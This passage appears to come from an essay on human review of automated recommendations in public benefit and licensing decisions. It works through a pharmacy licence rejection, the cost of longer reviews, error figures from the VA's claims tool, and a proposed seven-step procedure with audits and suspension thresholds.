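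If a city checked only the decisions that depart from the program's recommendation, it would miss every wrong rejection where the caseworker followed it. Suppose a program wrongly recommends refusing a benefit to 500 people, and caseworkers override 100 of those recommendations. The check would cover the 100 people who got the benefit and none of the 400 who were wrongly refused it.

The documented complaints procedure is a more definite weakness. A caseworker who reconsiders her own refusal has to admit a mistake to reverse it, and she will tend to read the file as she did before. A new reviewer has no mistake of her own to admit but can still copy the old reasoning, as happened in a new decision in the case of the Afghan refugee in Canada. Whoever hears Keller's appeal should therefore read her documents and her objection before the earlier letter.

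### Ten thousand files

The superior at Keller's authority signed forty letters in one afternoon. At forty every working day, the authority would issue 10,000 rejections in a year of 250 working days. The table assumes that a full-time reviewer can spend 1,500 hours a year on files and costs $60 an hour.

| | Three minutes each | Thirty minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff time** | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
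| **Full-time reviewers** | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| **Total cost** | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| **Cost per file** | $3 | $30 |

The longer review takes three more people, and whether they are worth paying for depends on how many more mistakes they find. Suppose 500 of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 100 of them when they spend three minutes on each case and 300 when they spend thirty. Preventing each additional wrong rejection then takes 22.5 hours of review, which costs $1,350. That is a small amount to spend to save a pharmacy, but a lot to save a $40 discount on an electricity bill. Counting wrong approvals would also change the calculation.

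The authority can spend more time on some files than on others. If 8,000 of the rejections depend on a simple omission, such as a missing pharmacist's name, and 2,000 require judgement, it could spend three minutes on each simple case and thirty on each of the others. That takes 1,400 hours, slightly less than one full-time post. But someone has to confirm that the simple cases are simple, because software that misread a form could send Keller's file to the wrong group.

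*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. He was discussing network security, not benefits or licences, and an agent there may take thousands of small technical steps a day, too many for anyone to approve each one. Keller's authority has forty files a day, so adding three reviewers is possible, though it may be difficult after a round of cuts. If the authority can't afford them, it could issue fewer automated recommendations.

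### Claims staff at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a closer comparison because its staff decide disability claims. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, VA official Robert Orifici said that a trained employee decides every claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski answered that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, making it harder to keep a human in the loop, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Both can be right, since employees can decide every claim but have too little time for each one.

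Before an employee works on a claim, the VA's Automated Decision Support tool collects the veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords, writes a summary, and determines whether the claim is ready or needs another medical examination. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the tool was handling up to 50,000 claims a month by April 2026. Spending thirty minutes on each would take 25,000 hours a month, or about 200 full-time staff. That is a small fraction of the 2,700 posts, though those examiners also had other work.

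More time will not help much if the employee spends it reviewing an incomplete summary. In a 2025 case, the appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records. The VA had denied his asthma claim without an examination.

KSL reports that the VA counted about 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in the 2021 financial year and more than 329,000 in 2026. The VA denies that the tool causes errors, and says it finds more of them because appeals to a higher-level reviewer quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. A fourfold increase would turn 66,000 errors into 264,000, so the growth in appeals could explain most of the rise. It doesn't explain why those reviewers sent back 35% of decisions in 2026, compared with 23% in 2021. The tool might have caused this increase, but so might a change in which veterans appealed. The published figures don't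 separate human errors from automated ones, and they include only errors found on appeal.

The VA also cites an accuracy rate of close to 94%, from a sample that includes approvals and denials. A combined rate can be high even when many denials are wrong. If 80% of the decisions in a sample were approvals and 98% of those were correct, the overall rate could be 94% with more than a fifth of the denials wrong. An authority that audits recommended rejections should report their accuracy separately.

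### Testing people and software together

Ben Green, who doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms, proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt a system. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that agencies should keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use. A sufficiently important change to a model would require a new legal process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. He expects this to reduce the overall burden, because one evaluation can support many decisions.

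Keller's authority would need to test the whole process, because a dossier on the software alone could describe an excellent model even if staff had only 90 seconds to review each file. It could, for instance, use old applications that experienced officials had decided again without time pressure. Staff would judge some of these files alone and others with the software, at their normal pace, and the authority would compare both sets of results with the software's results alone.

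Such a test is hard to do well. If 5% of 600 recommendations are wrong, the test contains only 30 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 12 of them, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The authority could add more wrong recommendations, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes will look harder than they would in ordinary work. They may also try harder because they know they are being tested. Where the law leaves room for judgement, the experienced officials may disagree about the correct answer.

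These difficulties justify adding a limited trial after the first test, with rare mistakes planted in the normal queue, but not skipping the test itself. The Dutch city was using Avola even though the official assessment, as quoted in the questions that de Troya and colleagues prepared for staff, recorded a lack of "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing it.

Agencies could fairly object that they never had to prove their officials were accurate before software was introduced. The test should therefore compare the new process with the existing one, not demand perfection from either. If officials alone wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants, and officials using the software wrongly reject 4% without approving more unfit ones, delaying the new process harms people too. A small regulator with 50 rejections a year may never have enough cases to tell which process is more accurate. It could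 pool its files with similar authorities, or use the software only to point out missing documents.

Caputo's idea of reopening the process after a major change to the model should also apply to major changes in how people review files. If managers cut the time per file from thirty minutes to three, they have a new process that nobody has tested, even though the software is the same.

### A procedure for Ruth Keller's application

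A workable procedure for the pharmacy authority could have seven steps.

1. Before she submits, Keller sees every field that the software has filled in, with the phrase it relied on, and can correct it.
2. The reviewer reads her documents while the system hides the stream, score, recommendation and draft letter. He records a provisional answer with the fact, document and rule behind it.
3. The system then shows its recommendation and the facts that led to it. He checks any new fact against the original document. If the fact is something another authority did, he confirms it with that authority.
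4. He makes his decision and gives the same kind of explanation whether he agrees with the software or not. He has no target for either answer.
5. If he intends to reject her, the authority tells Keller which fact counts against her and gives her 14 days to reply.
6. If the case turns on a judgement, such as what counts as good conduct, another official reads the file without seeing his conclusion. The responsible official settles any disagreement, and reads the file before she signs a rejection.
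7. The letter uses the reasons that the officials recorded. If Keller appeals, someone who has not worked on her case starts again from the documents.

Keller would probably correct the false entry at step 1. If she missed it, the reviewer would find attachment 14 at step 2, and a call to the old regulator at step 3 would confirm that nobody had withdrawn the licence.

The authority records the software version, the data it used, its output, and when each official first saw that output. It also records the provisional answer, the documents each official opened, Keller's reply, the final reasons, and the names of the people who made the decision. The authority keeps these records until every deadline for an appeal or court case has passed.

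If an official spends thirty minutes on each of the authority's 10,000 files, and a second official spends the same time on 2,000 of them, the reviews take 6,000 hours a year. Twenty test files a month and an audit of 100 confirmed rejections each quarter add 320 hours. The total is equivalent to 4.2 full-time staff, not counting the time needed to prepare the test files, handle replies and hear appeals.

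The authority suspends the tool if a quarterly audit finds three or more wrong rejections among the 100. If 5% of its confirmed rejections are wrong, an audit has about an 88% chance of triggering the suspension. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 8%, or roughly one needless suspension every three years. The authority sets this limit before it starts using the tool, so that managers can't raise it after seeing the results.

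A single error is enough to suspend the tool if its cause could affect other files. During a suspension, reviewers continue to decide from the documents without recommendations, and the system owner looks for everyone the fault may have harmed. In Keller's case, the owner would start with every application in which the software had changed "surrendered" to "withdrawn", and the authority would reopen those rejections without waiting for appeals.
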